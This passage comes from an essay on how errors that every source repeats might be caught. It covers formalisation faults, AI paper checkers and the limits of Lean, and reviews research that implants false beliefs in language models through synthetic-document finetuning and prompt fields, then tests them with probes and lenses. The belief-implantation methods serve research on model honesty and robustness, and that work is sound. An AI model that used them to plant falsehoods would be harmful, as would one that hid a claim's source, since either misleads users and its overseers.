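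Nie and colleagues had formalised parts of the same classification, and they describe who diagnosed each fault. One was in a textbook by Bertram Huppert, in a theorem that lists the possible subgroups of the groups PSL₂(pᶠ), where p is a prime. One entry on the list combines a group of pᵐ elements with a cycle of t elements. With d equal to 2 when p is odd, the two versions of the condition on t are:

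| Version | First condition | Second condition |
|---|---|---|
| As printed | t divides (pᵐ − 1)/d | t divides pᶠ − 1 |
| Corrected | t divides pᵐ − 1 | t divides (pᶠ − 1)/d |

The printed and corrected conditions give different results for PSL₂(9), which has the same structure as the even rearrangements of six objects. One of these rearrangements moves 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 3 to 1, and another swaps 1 with 2 and 4 with 5. Together they generate a group of six elements, with p = 3, f = 2, m = 1 and t = 2. The printed condition excludes this group because 2 does not divide (3 − 1)/2 = 1, but the corrected condition allows it because 2 divides both 3 − 1 = 2 and (9 − 1)/2 = 4.

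In this case the AI agents found counterexamples, and people then worked out the correct statement. Another fault was a misprint in a definition, which named a group M where the argument needs a different group, H. The agents repeatedly tried and failed to prove a proposition that depends on the definition, and people traced the failure to the misprint. The same misprint appears in two of the standard books on the subject, so comparing them would not have revealed it. Another team had formalised the same theorem years earlier and may have met the problem, so its code may already have contained a correction.

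The agents fixed some simpler faults themselves, restoring a missing condition that the surrounding text supplied and correcting an index in a proof. Such small repairs are normal. In *Mathematics and the Formal Turn*, Avigad (2023) quotes the team that formalised the proof of the Kepler conjecture, about the densest packing of spheres, as having corrected hundreds of small errors. Avigad separately mentions one major correction. Most conflicts that formalisation turns up therefore concern how authors wrote an argument down, and the theorem is still true.

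People working on the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem found a more serious fault in 2024. They needed the theory of divided powers, which gives a substitute for xⁿ/n! where division by n! is impossible. According to Bernstein's list, Lemma 8 in a 1976 paper by Norbert Roby, part of the foundations of this theory, seems to be false. An appendix to a 1978 book by Pierre Berthelot and Arthur Ogus offered another route to the theory, but it contained errors too.

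The entry on the list that comes closest to a universal error is a theorem in abstract algebra that Jan-Erik Roos published in 1961. Amnon Neeman, who outlined a counterexample in 2002, wrote that many people had known and used the theorem in the meantime. The fault took 41 years to find, and a person found it without a proof checker. Bernstein also records an explanation from Vladimir Voevodsky, a mathematician who took up formal proof partly because of errors like this. Voevodsky said that people hardly ever check a technical argument in detail if they trust its author and it resembles arguments they know to be correct.

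### A multiplication and a conjecture

Some errors need far less work. In 2024 a study of flame retardants in black plastic household goods estimated that kitchen utensils could expose a person to 34,700 nanograms of one chemical a day. The authors compared this with a safety limit of 7,000 nanograms per kilogram of body weight. For an adult of 60 kg, they gave the limit as 42,000 nanograms, but

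60 kg × 7,000 ng/kg = 420,000 ng.

The estimated exposure was therefore 8% of the limit, not the 83% that the printed figure implied. News reports had already spread the warning when the chemist Joe Schwarcz noticed the mistake, and the authors then published a correction. Using only the paper, an advisor could have found the error before it was corrected, but could not have determined whether 7,000 nanograms per kilogram is the right limit or whether the exposure estimate is sound.

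In 1946, Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. He conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and mathematicians generally expected this to be true. In May 2026, an OpenAI model produced the first known disproof, which nine outside mathematicians verified.

Texts about the problem had called the claim a conjecture, so they shared a mistaken expectation, not a false statement of fact. That expectation still affects an advisor, which may only try to prove such a conjecture when it should also look for a counterexample.

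In 2026, somebody announced a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra. *Formal Conjectures* (2026), which describes a public collection of mathematical problems written in Lean, reports that a formal proof has confirmed the counterexample. The collection already contained the statement of the conjecture, so nobody could have adjusted its wording to suit the proof.

### AI checkers on published papers

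These cases are weak evidence of how well AI finds errors in general, because failures seldom become news. Two studies from 2025 measured this ability, with very different results.

*To Err Is Human*, by Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues, describes a checker built on OpenAI's GPT-5 that looks for objective mistakes in published AI papers, such as wrong formulas, derivations, calculations and tables. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, a precision of 83.2%. Most were minor. The checker reported an average of 5.9 mistakes per paper from the 2025 NeurIPS conference, so if its precision was similar there, about one per paper was a false alarm.

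*When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, by Son, Hong and colleagues, introduced SPOT, a benchmark of 83 published papers with 91 known errors serious enough to have led to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of them, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported matched a known one.

Much of the gap in precision probably comes from the scoring. SPOT counts a report as a false alarm unless it matches an error on the list, even if the model has found a real mistake that nobody had recorded. *To Err Is Human* asked experts to judge each report, so a misprinted subscript counts as a success. The checkers also used different models, both now more than a year old. The 6.1% therefore likely understates what current models can do, and the 83.2% does not measure how many serious errors a checker misses.

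Neither study isolates universal errors. A checker can find many of the mistakes they cover by comparing one part of a paper with another, as with the multiplication error in the study of black plastic. But if a paper correctly applies a false formula from the literature, the checker has to rederive the formula to find the error, and nothing in the paper indicates a need to do so.

### What a formal proof cannot check

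Krippendorf and colleagues separate three questions about a formalised argument in physics: whether the proof establishes the formal statement, whether that statement expresses the intended claim, and whether the assumptions are right for the system being studied. A proof checker can settle only the first question.

*AxQM* (Yin, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a wrong translation. Someone could translate "one plus one is two" into Lean as One + One = Two, with both One and Two defined as 0. Lean would accept the proof, since 0 + 0 = 0, but the theorem would have nothing to do with the original claim.

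Real mistranslations are harder to see, and they are common. *Formal Conjectures* reports that contributors have corrected 291 of them in its collection of 7,559 statements. In an audit of 100 statements, at least 14 did not match their source. Seven had shifted slightly in meaning but were still reasonable problems, four could not be proved as written, and three were weaker than the intended claim. Weaker statements are the most dangerous for an advisor, because a proof of one looks like a proof of the full claim.

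The problem may be worse in physics. In *FormalScience*, Meadows, Zhang and Freitas (2026) had language models translate 200 university-level physics problems into Lean, with a physicist supervising. Lean accepted all 200 translations, but an AI judge rated only 72% as preserving the logic of the original. That figure is uncertain because AI judges make mistakes, and a second, smaller judge generally gave lower scores.

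A translation can contain the same mistake that Lean exposed in the 2006 Higgs paper. Yin and colleagues found an example in another set of test problems, where the task was to prove that an error f(m) shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, meaning that a single constant K satisfies f(m) ≤ K/m for every m. The formal statement instead let K depend on m, so it could be proved by choosing K = m·f(m), even if the error never shrinks. Lean catches a misplaced "for every" in a proof, but if the mistake is in the statement, Lean checks the proof against the wrong statement.

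A derivation can also assume its conclusion in its definitions or hypotheses. Suppose the task is to show that a body starting from rest with constant acceleration a travels a distance at²/2 in time t. Yin and colleagues point out that one could define the distance as at²/2 and then prove that it equals at²/2. That proof is valid but contains no physics, whereas a physical derivation would start from a position whose second derivative is a and integrate twice to get the formula.

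This is a particular danger with universal errors. A model that has learned a false formula may write it into a definition, where it looks like a harmless convention. Any proof that uses the definition will then agree with the formula and seem to support it.

Nie and colleagues' agents made this kind of mistake without noticing. They translated one theorem with its conclusions among its assumptions, then proved it trivially. The error became apparent when they tried to use the theorem in a later proof, because they first had to prove the conclusions it was supposed to establish.

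Using a result is therefore a good test of its translation. Krippendorf and colleagues recommend proving known properties and special cases of each new definition, as programmers write tests for their code. In Yin and colleagues' library of quantum mechanics, which covers most of a textbook, the typical theorem or exercise shares 84% of the definitions and lemmas it uses with at least one other. A wrong definition would have had to go undetected through many proofs, though Yin and colleagues do not claim that this guarantees correct definitions. Proving known properties also helps less if those properties come from the same texts as the error.

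Lean is software and can have faults. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a fake proof that exploited one. A command that lists a proof's axioms showed one more than the usual three, which meant the proof relied on Lean's compiler as well as the small program that normally checks each step. An advisor given someone else's formal proof should look at its list of axioms, and preferably run the proof through a second checker.

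No proof checker can detect false physical premises. Someone could assume that gravity falls with the cube of distance and prove in Lean, with every step correct, that Jupiter's year lasts 27 Earth years. Krippendorf and colleagues advise writing such assumptions into the theorem as explicit conditions instead of adding them to Lean as axioms. The theorem would then read "if gravity falls with the cube of distance, Jupiter's year lasts 27 Earth years". That statement is true, and anyone who knows that Jupiter's year lasts 11.9 Earth years can use it to refute the assumed law.

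## Whether a model can reason its way out of a falsehood it was taught

Tooby-Smith and the teams that formalised group theory set out to check particular proofs. But an advisor that has learned a falsehood may have no reason to check it, and may defend it when someone asks. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tested this by teaching language models false facts and then pressing them to find the mistake.

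### Twenty-four false facts

Slocum and colleagues taught models falsehoods by training them on generated documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning. Most of their tests used Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model that Meta had already trained as a chat assistant. Each copy of the model learned one of 24 falsehoods, which were grouped into four levels of plausibility.

| Grade | Facts | Example | What the original training data held |
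|---|---|---|---|
| Egregious | 9 | Gravity falls with the cube of distance | Basic science or history that contradicts the claim |
| Subtle | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge that contradicts it on inspection |
| Event before the data ended | 5 | Kansas voters removed abortion rights from the state constitution in 2022 | Reports of what really happened |
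| Event after the data ended | 5 | The US government dropped its April 2025 tariff plan within days | Nothing on the event |

For each falsehood, Slocum and colleagues started with a description, several paragraphs long, of a world in which it was true. The description included background, supporting reasons and consequences, which settled questions that the claim alone leaves open. For instance, if gravity weakened with the cube of distance, the Earth's year would have a different length unless something else kept it the same. A language model then wrote 40,000 documents set in that world, such as textbook passages, news articles and academic papers. They averaged about 500 tokens (words or parts of words) and cost about $80 per falsehood to generate. For training, the researchers mixed them with 40,000 ordinary web pages.

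For comparison, Slocum and colleagues also tried stating the falsehood in the model's instructions, and editing the parameters that seemed to store the true fact. Models with the falsehood in their instructions used it readily but often dropped it when challenged. Editing tended to change one answer but not related ones. Only the models trained on documents treated most of the falsehoods much as they treated facts from their original training, which is what the researchers mean by belief.

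### How the falsehood spreads to other answers

Some of the tests never mentioned the false fact. One model had learned that professional bakers bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. Slocum and colleagues asked it to write code for a smart oven, to advise on safety rules in commercial bakeries, and to estimate how much bakeries spend on maintaining their equipment. Another model judged whether each answer was consistent with the false fact or the true one.

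The trained models mostly answered as if the false facts were true, though less often when the facts were egregious. Some false facts also affected answers on distantly related topics. For example, the inverse-cube law changed a model's estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

This is a problem for consistency checks, which can expose a falsehood only while some related answers still reflect the truth. If learning the falsehood also shifts those answers to match it, a check may find no conflict. Training models for consistency, as Pres and colleagues propose, carries the same risk, but here the answers shifted without any such training.

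How far the falsehood spread depended on how varied the documents were. When Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but generated them from fewer distinct prompts, the models still repeated the falsehood when asked about it directly, but applied it much less to related tasks. A false formula that appears in textbooks, exercises, software and news reports should therefore spread widely through a model's answers, but a false figure that every source copies in the same sentence may stay isolated, which would leave more contradictions for an advisor to find.

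### Told to answer from first principles

Another test added a warning to the model's instructions that it had just been finetuned on something false, and a request to answer according to what it actually believed, using common sense and first principles. This only slightly reduced how often the trained models gave the false answer. The model trained on the false Kansas result still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. The original model, given the same claim only in its instructions, correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment.

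The model couldn't derive how Kansas voted from first principles, so it could only have recovered by using what it had learned earlier instead of what it was taught later. The instruction is a fairer test of reasoning for the claims about gravity or Roman concrete, where an argument could bear on the answer. The taught beliefs were weaker for some of the egregious facts.

Slocum and colleagues also showed each model an answer that stated the falsehood it had been taught, said the answer came from a different model with some false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with it. The trained models usually missed the falsehood unless it was one of the least plausible. The Kansas model raised a muddled objection about whether courts were still blocking a six-week abortion ban, then again concluded that the amendment had passed.

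Finally, the trained models debated Claude 4 Sonnet, which had four turns to change their minds and to point out contradictions that followed from the falsehood. The trained models mostly kept their position and often tried to persuade their opponent with supporting details from the training documents.

Refusing to give up the false claim in these debates was not always a failure of reasoning. In the published debate with the trained Kansas model, the opponent objected that a margin of 52% to 48% was too narrow to have such immediate legal effects. But a narrow win still changes a constitution, so there was no contradiction. Against the model that had the claim only in its instructions, the main objection was that a campaign for "reasonable restrictions" would not have led straight to a six-week ban. This was no contradiction either, because political campaigns often play down their aims,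 but the model eventually conceded that its account was problematic. It moved towards the truth for a bad reason. An advisor that yields to arguments like this would also abandon true claims, and a fuller test would measure how often the same pressure makes it do so.

In a related test, Slocum and colleagues showed the models outside facts that actually conflicted with the falsehood. The models rarely gave up the falsehood. They often kept both claims and replied that the matter required a nuanced understanding.

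Search results did change many answers. When a simulated web search returned the true account, the trained models gave the false answer much less often. But a search result supporting the falsehood had a comparable effect on the original model, which had learned the truth. The models were following the search result, whether it was true or false. If every source contains the error, every search returns the false account.

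### More time to think

A model that reasons for longer has more chances to notice that something is wrong. To test this, Slocum and colleagues taught six of the falsehoods to Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model that can reason in writing before it answers. They varied the length of its reasoning in four ways:

- asking for 0, 2, 10 or 30 steps
- asking for increasingly rigorous analysis
- asking it to think for anything from five seconds to a full working day
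- cutting off or extending its reasoning at a set number of tokens.

Each time, they told it to consider how reliable its knowledge was and whether it contradicted anything else it knew.

None of the methods consistently reduced the false answers. The test stopped at 1,200 tokens because the model began to repeat itself after that. The model switched between the false and the true position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. It usually switched to the truth on egregious falsehoods, but to the falsehood on more plausible ones.

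In one published example, Qwen's reasoning about what temperature to use for baking a cake includes the common advice of 350°F but concludes that 450°F, the false value it was taught, is best. Like the repair programs in some cases, it resolved the conflict the wrong way.

The choice of facts limits what this test can show about rederivation:

| Falsehood taught to Qwen | Could an argument refute it? |
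|---|---|
| Bakers bake cakes at 450°F | Partly, from what heat does to batter |
| Programmers widely use an "ignore below" comment that reviewers skip | No, this is a matter of record |
| Antarctic bedrock would rise 15 metres a year after the ice sheet collapsed | Perhaps, from geophysics |
| Roman concrete absorbs methane and seals its own cracks | Perhaps, from chemistry |
| A US drug advisory committee voted 12–0 for an ALS drug in 2022 | No |
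| Kansas voters approved the 2022 amendment | No |

The six falsehoods did not include the inverse-cube law, which a short calculation can refute. Half of the six could not be checked by derivation, so extra reasoning could help with those only by bringing back an older memory.

The claim about Antarctica did include figures that a model could check against each other. As Slocum and colleagues summarise it, the bedrock would rise 500 to 550 metres in total, with 85% of that rise complete within 25 years. At the claimed rate of 15 metres a year, it would rise only 375 metres in that time, but 85% of even the lower total is 425 metres. A model could have found this mismatch with two multiplications, though it might have explained it away by supposing that 15 metres was a rough average.

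Slocum and colleagues suspect that current training gives models no reason to question firmly held beliefs. Most exercises reward answers that agree with accepted knowledge, so doubting it would rarely be rewarded. They think later training might teach models to question such beliefs, but might also leave this out as a niche skill. The limit of 1,200 tokens matters too, because current reasoning models can write far more than that on a hard problem without repeating themselves.

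### Using a law and then rejecting it

The model that had learned the inverse-cube law used it to solve physics problems. But when Slocum and colleagues asked the model to criticise a text that stated the law, it correctly identified the law as false.

The model probably still had the inverse-square law from its original training, and the two tasks drew on different memories. Someone solving an exercise can apply the formula without asking whether it is right, as a critic must. The models were also poor at defending egregious falsehoods when shown full descriptions of the false world and the real one side by side and asked which was likelier.

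Besides answering a question as usual, an advisor can use this by putting the claim into a short text, attributing the text to another model, and asking itself in a fresh session what is wrong with it. Slocum and colleagues found that naming another model as the author sometimes helped more than telling the model that it had written the text itself. Asking what is wrong implies that there is a mistake, so the model will also object to true claims, and any objection still needs checking.

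The model may not have worked anything out. It had read the correct law many times before it read the false cube law, so it could have rejected the false one from memory. A better test would give it the distances and periods of the planets and ask how the Sun's pull changes with distance, as in the orbit calculation for Jupiter. If every source contained the error, an advisor would have no earlier memory of the truth and would have to derive it.

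### Older knowledge against newer documents

With a taught falsehood, unlike a universal error, the model had already learned the truth, or much that pointed to it, for all but the most recent events. This should make recovery easier, but other differences should make it harder. The model was trained on the false documents last, and they contained about 20 million tokens on a single subject, including explanations it could use to defend the claim.

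Several results suggest that a model's older knowledge makes it harder to teach the model a falsehood. The more probability a model gave to a false answer before training, the more firmly it held the falsehood afterward, and this probability explained about 60% of the variation between facts on most tests. The more plausible falsehoods took hold after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, while egregious ones kept getting stronger with more. Egregious falsehoods also needed varied documents. When Slocum and colleagues repeated 2,000 documents many times instead of using 40,000 different ones, false answers about the invented programming comment fell from 80% to 50%.

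If contrary knowledge makes a model slower to learn a falsehood, the model should learn an error more easily when every source repeats it. True beliefs that imply the error is false could still slow the learning, as knowledge of observed orbits might for an inverse-cube law of gravity.

The models showed little sign of discounting unreliable documents. Replacing invented experts and institutions with famous ones, or removing them, made almost no difference. In another version, every document opened with a warning that it was synthetic and meant to make language models believe something false. The warning weakened belief in egregious facts but had little or no effect on the others, even though the models could easily recognise the documents as false when asked. Only training on chats in which the model was told to pretend that the claim was true prevented the belief completely.

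So a model may learn a claim from texts it would reject if it examined them, which is another reason to trace a claim back to the documents it came from.

The 24 facts also leave out the case that matters most for rederivation, a falsehood that reasoning could refute but that nothing in the training data corrected. Only the five most recent events had no correction in the original training data, and nobody could have derived them. Some of the false versions even seemed more likely beforehand, because the true events, such as the fall of the Assad government in Syria, were surprising. The false claims that an argument could refute, such as the one about the law of gravity, all had corrections in the data.

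A closer test would use a false claim that no source in the training corpus corrects but that a model could correct by derivation. Developers could replace the inverse-square law of gravity with an inverse-cube law throughout a corpus, remove everything calculated from the original law, and keep the observed orbits. They would then train a model from scratch and ask it to derive the law. This would be expensive, and a single overlooked textbook could invalidate the test by giving the model the correct law.

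### Looking for doubt inside the model

A model might state a falsehood while its internal activity still marks the claim as false. Developers could then check that activity instead of relying on what the model writes. Slocum and colleagues trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to tell true statements from false ones by the activity they produce in the model. The probe usually classed the taught falsehoods as true and the corresponding true statements as false. The exceptions were mainly egregious falsehoods.

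They then searched more thoroughly, using probes trained to separate truth from falsehood. They taught a smaller, 8-billion-parameter model 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 subjects on which they gave it no training. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the one left out. The probes caught most of the taught falsehoods, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events.

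Some of that success may come from the documents' style. The generated texts contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, and the probes seem to have used this difference. Texts that repeat a universal error wouldn't have it, because their authors consider the claim ordinary. A probe would then have to rely on a real conflict with the model's other knowledge, if there was one.

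In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for internal doubt in another way. They wanted a single model to accept any claim placed in a marked field of its instructions, so that researchers would not need to train a new model for each falsehood. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about many false facts, with the relevant fact in the marked field before each document, and then tested it on claims it had not been trained on.

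They counted an answer as showing belief only if it used the claim and did not cite the instructions as its source. On simple questions, the rate rose with the number of facts used in training:

| Training facts | Answers showing belief in a new false claim |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 9% |
| 100 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 86% |

Sutradhar and Roger used a Jacobian lens, which translates activity in a model's middle layers into the words it points towards. They measured how strongly words such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken" appeared. In the original model, these words appeared clearly when the instructions contained a false claim. In the newly trained model, they appeared no more strongly for a false claim than for a true one. In models that had learned one falsehood from documents, in the usual way, the words still appeared for other false claims, but not for the one the model had learned.

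An advisor that has learned a falsehood may therefore show no internal sign that the claim is false, even if it recognises other falsehoods well. But the lens detects only one kind of sign, and a conflict that takes several steps to work out might not show up until the model has taken those steps.

The new model was easier to talk out of a claim than models trained on that claim alone. In one test, the user asked whether it was sure, then told it that authoritative references stated the opposite. Sutradhar and Roger trained it further, rewarding it for using the claim without mentioning its instructions. This made it hold to the claim more firmly, but it still abandoned the claim more often than the other models did. They warn that this training may have taught it to hide where the claim came from without deepening the belief. The test also measures deference more than reasoning, since the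 user offers no argument. And if every source contained the same error, no user could truthfully say that the references disagree with it.

Another of their results suggests that ordinary finetuning on false documents may make models unusually credulous. They asked models whether various names belonged to real or fictional things, including invented ones such as a river called the Ondari. Models trained on documents about a single falsehood lost much of their ability to tell the difference, while the model trained on many facts kept most of it. Some of the failures to recover from a taught falsehood could be a side effect of this damage, which an advisor that picked up a universal error in ordinary training would not have. Slocum and colleagues may have limited the problem by mixing in ordinary web pages.

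Researchers also disagree about how far instructions alone can change what a model believes. In Slocum and colleagues' tests, models usually abandoned claims given in their instructions when pressed. But Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt sometimes appears to genuinely change a model's beliefs, so a model that contradicts what it output in another conversation may be answering honestly both times. The effect probably depends on the claim and the wording. This possibility gives an advisor another reason to keep the accepted answer out of the prompt when rederiving a claim.

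### Models that have read only old texts

A model trained only on old books, which researchers call a vintage language model, can learn errors without anyone implanting them. A corpus that ends in 1930 contains the mistakes everyone made in 1930 but not the later corrections.

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text published before 1931, including books, newspapers, scientific journals, patents and court rulings. It was the largest such model they knew of in April. They also used the same design and amount of computing to train a modern twin on web pages.

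Levine and colleagues' clearest test of reasoning beyond the corpus was programming, since nobody had built a digital computer by 1930. They showed a series of vintage models a few short Python programs, then gave them 100 attempts at each new problem. The models solved a few, all with one-line programs or small changes to an example. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, one model wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus sign.

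The vintage models did far worse than models trained on the web, but improved slowly with size. Their successes show that a model can pick up a little of an unfamiliar skill from examples. Finding an error is a different task because the model has to reject something it has learned. The vintage models didn't have to do that, since nothing they had read about programming was wrong.

Michael Hla came closer to that task with a smaller model of 3.3 billion parameters, trained on 22 billion tokens of text from before 1900. Hla described conflicts between classical physics and observation, and asked the model to draw a conclusion. Occasionally it correctly rejected the classical assumption. Further training on physics texts made its answers lean more strongly towards classical ideas, as one would expect if those texts all took the ideas for granted.

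There are good reasons for Hla's cautious conclusion. The prompts named the contradiction, so the model did not have to find the conflicting claims itself. Occasional successes among many attempts can also be luck. Someone who already knows the modern answer can recognise those successes, but when everyone shares an error, nobody can pick out an advisor's good answers.

### When the future leaks in

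A vintage model's success is weak evidence of reasoning if its corpus contained the correction. Old texts can include later introductions and footnotes by editors, and some modern documents are misdated. Levine and colleagues filtered their corpus with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but some later text got through. An earlier version of talkie with 7 billion parameters could name Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936 and list New Deal laws. The 13-billion-parameter version has some information about the Second World War, the United Nations and the division of Germany.

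Modern AI systems for transcribing scans of old books are more accurate than older programs, but they sometimes insert modern facts. The older programs garble the text. With the same amount of computing, models trained on this garbled text reached only 30% of the performance of models trained on human transcriptions, or 70% after simple automatic cleaning.

Turning a vintage model into a chat assistant exposes it to more modern influence. Levine and colleagues built their first exercises from etiquette manuals, cookbooks and encyclopedias of the period. For later stages they used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to rate talkie's answers and Claude Opus 4.6 as a partner in practice conversations. After this training, the smaller version wrote in modern-style lists. Hla's later training also relied on modern models. A modern judge has been trained on modern answers, so it may reward responses that point towards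 them even when it is only asked to rate how well the model follows instructions.

If even one sentence stating the correction leaks into a model's training corpus, the error is no longer universal there, because a minority of the text has the right answer. Anyone who reports that a vintage model has corrected an old mistake should therefore search its corpus for the correction, including paraphrases. The search can also find an overlooked contemporary who had the right answer, as Hall did with Erdős's conjecture.

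Failures are also hard to interpret, because a vintage model that misses an error may just be a weak model. Talkie scored below its modern twin on standard tests. Removing questions that would have made no sense in 1930 closed about half the gap, and Levine and colleagues suspect that poor scans and a different mix of subjects explain much of the rest. They were already training a larger model in April, and estimated that they could collect enough old text for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT.

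### Mercury's orbit and the need for new axioms

Levine and colleagues mention a harder test that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed. The test is whether a model that had read everything up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Tom Zahavy has given a reason to expect failure, arguing that language models can deduce consequences from new axioms but cannot invent the axioms.

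The orbit of Mercury shows the difference. By 1900 astronomers knew that the planet's closest point to the Sun was shifting by about 43 arcseconds a century more than Newton's law could explain (an arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree). General relativity gives an extra shift, in radians per orbit, of

6πGM / (c²a(1 − e²)),

where GM/c² is 1.48 km for the Sun, and Mercury's orbit has a = 57.9 million km and e = 0.206. This comes to 5.0 × 10⁻⁷ radians per orbit. Over the 415 orbits that Mercury completes in a century, it adds up to 43 arcseconds. Once someone has supplied the theory, a model can easily do this calculation. Nothing in the texts of 1900 supplies it.

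Those texts did allow other repairs. Some astronomers supposed that an unseen planet was pulling on Mercury. In 1894 Asaph Hall suggested that gravity might fall with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of exactly 2. For a nearly circular orbit, an exponent of 2 + δ shifts the point closest to the Sun by about πδ radians per revolution, so Hall's figure also gives 43 arcseconds a century. An advisor that looked only at Mercury could have accepted any of these explanations.

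Even if Zahavy is right, his argument applies much more to correcting errors than to detecting them. An advisor in 1900 needed no new axiom to find that Newton's law, the observations of Mercury and the list of known bodies could not all be right, and it could have reported that conflict without explaining it.

Many errors can be corrected without new axioms. The false theorem about the Higgs potential, the arithmetic slip in the study of black plastic and the inverse-cube law can all be shown to be wrong using premises that people already accept, as the unit distance conjecture was. Zahavy's argument would matter most where every text shares a mistaken framework and the observations that expose it are already published.

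It is also unclear how sharply deducing differs from inventing, since a model could propose many axioms, deduce what each implies, and keep those that fit the observations. But as Hall's exponent shows, a bad guess can fit as well as a good one until someone tests it against other observations. Hla's model is only slight evidence that models can do better, because it was small and had help from the prompt.

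A model can use an anomaly only if it notices it. Ding and Li (2025) found that models can miss anomalies in experimental results, which fits with how rarely Qwen changed its position once it had begun to argue for one. An advisor might therefore do better to derive what a claim predicts and write it down before looking at the measurement, because a gap between the predicted and measured numbers is harder to overlook than an oddity in a long set of results.

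Most of these experiments used models that are now well behind the best. Stronger models can reason for much longer and write programs to check their calculations, which should help them catch false claims such as the inverse-cube law. Sutradhar and Roger also expect falsehoods to become harder to implant, because more capable models know more and are better at noticing conflicts.

The evidence so far suggests that more capable models are no better at rejecting falsehoods they were taught. Slocum and colleagues taught six falsehoods to models with between 1 billion and 72 billion parameters, and the larger models held them at least as firmly as the smaller ones. The falsehoods also took hold especially well in OpenAI's GPT-4.1, the most capable model they tested. However, none of the six concerned the law of gravity, so the comparison measures how well larger models absorb what they read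 and provides little evidence of how well they could derive the right law from orbital data if asked.

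## Why errors that agree with everything else pass every check

A capable model could derive the right law of gravity from orbital data because astronomers measured the orbits without using the law. If the first surveyors of a reservoir misread its depth, the error is harder to catch, because every later figure either repeats their reading or follows from it. An advisor then has nothing independent to compare their reading with.

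### Two worlds with the same texts

Imagine two possible worlds. In one, the reservoir is 15 metres deep and the surveyors read 15. In the other, it is 12 metres deep and they misread it as 15. Every later writer relied on the surveyors, so the two worlds contain the same texts, word for word. No advisor can then get the depth right in both:

1. The advisor knows about the reservoir only from its corpus.
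2. The corpus is the same in both worlds, so the advisor's answer is the same too.
3. The right answer is 15 metres in one world and 12 in the other.
4. The advisor's answer is therefore wrong in at least one of them.

This argument also applies to consistency checks and rederivation, because both start from what the corpus contains. A larger model, longer reasoning or a proof checker changes the calculation but not the input. Answering at random does not help either. If the advisor answers "15 metres" with probability q, it is wrong with probability 1 − q in the first world and at least q in the second, so the two error rates sum to at least 100%. The advisor can decline to answer, but that doesn't reveal the depth.

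Bayes' rule expresses the same point in odds:

odds after reading the corpus = odds before × P(corpus in world 1) / P(corpus in world 2)

The corpus would be exactly the same whether the published depth is right or wrong, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the odds don't change. The advisor may still have good reason to prefer the published depth of 15 metres. If surveyors misread one depth in fifty, it is 98% likely to be right. But the matching published capacity should not raise that probability, because somebody calculated the capacity from that depth.

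The argument requires both worlds to be possible. A reservoir could have had either depth, but in mathematics one of the two worlds is often impossible. No finite perfect difference set can contain {1, 2, 4, 8, 13}, so Erdős's conjecture could be refuted from the definitions alone, whatever the texts assumed.

### The human chromosome count

A human cell normally has 46 chromosomes, the threadlike structures that carry its genes, but from the 1920s until 1956 biologists believed it had 48.

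The earliest counts of human chromosomes, which began in the 1890s, came to about 24. Kevles (1985) explains in *Human Chromosomes* that cell biologists were using tissue from corpses, in which chromosomes quickly clump together. In 1912 the Belgian cell biologist Hans von Winiwarter used fresh tissue from surgery and reported 47 for men and 48 for women.

Theophilus Painter, at the University of Texas, then found the small Y chromosome that von Winiwarter had missed in men. His short preliminary note, *The Y-Chromosome in Mammals* (Painter, 1921), gave counts from 45 to 48 and added that the clearest cells showed only 46. Because the X and the Y form a pair, Painter expected an even total, which left 46 or 48. He kept both possibilities open and offered samples to any experienced cytologist who wanted to check. By the middle of that year he was telling a colleague that the best counts gave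 48, and he settled on that number in his full report of 1923. According to *History and evolution of cytogenetics* (Ferguson-Smith, 2015), at least 40 studies confirmed it over the next three decades.

The count of 48 human chromosomes agreed with the other evidence. It was even, it matched von Winiwarter's count for women, and Painter had found exactly half as many, 24, in developing sperm cells. Chimpanzees, gorillas and orangutans also have 48. An advisor trained on the textbooks of 1950 could have doubled 24 and reported that the figures agreed. It could not have derived the number, because no theory predicts how many chromosomes a species should have. Reasoning had taken Painter as far as "46 or 48", and deciding between them required looking at cells.

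Chromosomes were hard to count. Cytologists sliced tissue into thin sections, and the blade often cut through a nucleus, so pieces of the same chromosome could be counted in two sections. Chromosomes also lay across each other, and one bent chromosome could look like two straight ones. Every count required judgement, and Kevles thinks the accepted number influenced it.

In 1952 the cytologist Tao-Chiuh Hsu found that a dilute salt solution makes cells swell, which spreads their chromosomes apart. This gave Hsu a much better view of the chromosomes than Painter had. Hsu later recalled that in many cells "I had difficulty in getting the count to equal 48", but still reported 48.

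Joe Hin Tjio and Albert Levan, in Lund, Sweden, combined this treatment with three others. They grew the cells in culture, which gave them plenty of dividing cells. They added colchicine, a plant chemical that stops division when chromosomes are most compact. They then squashed the cells flat under glass instead of slicing them. *The Chromosome Number of Man* (Tjio and Levan, 1956) reports counts from lung cells of four embryos. Of 265 dividing cells, 261 had 46 chromosomes.

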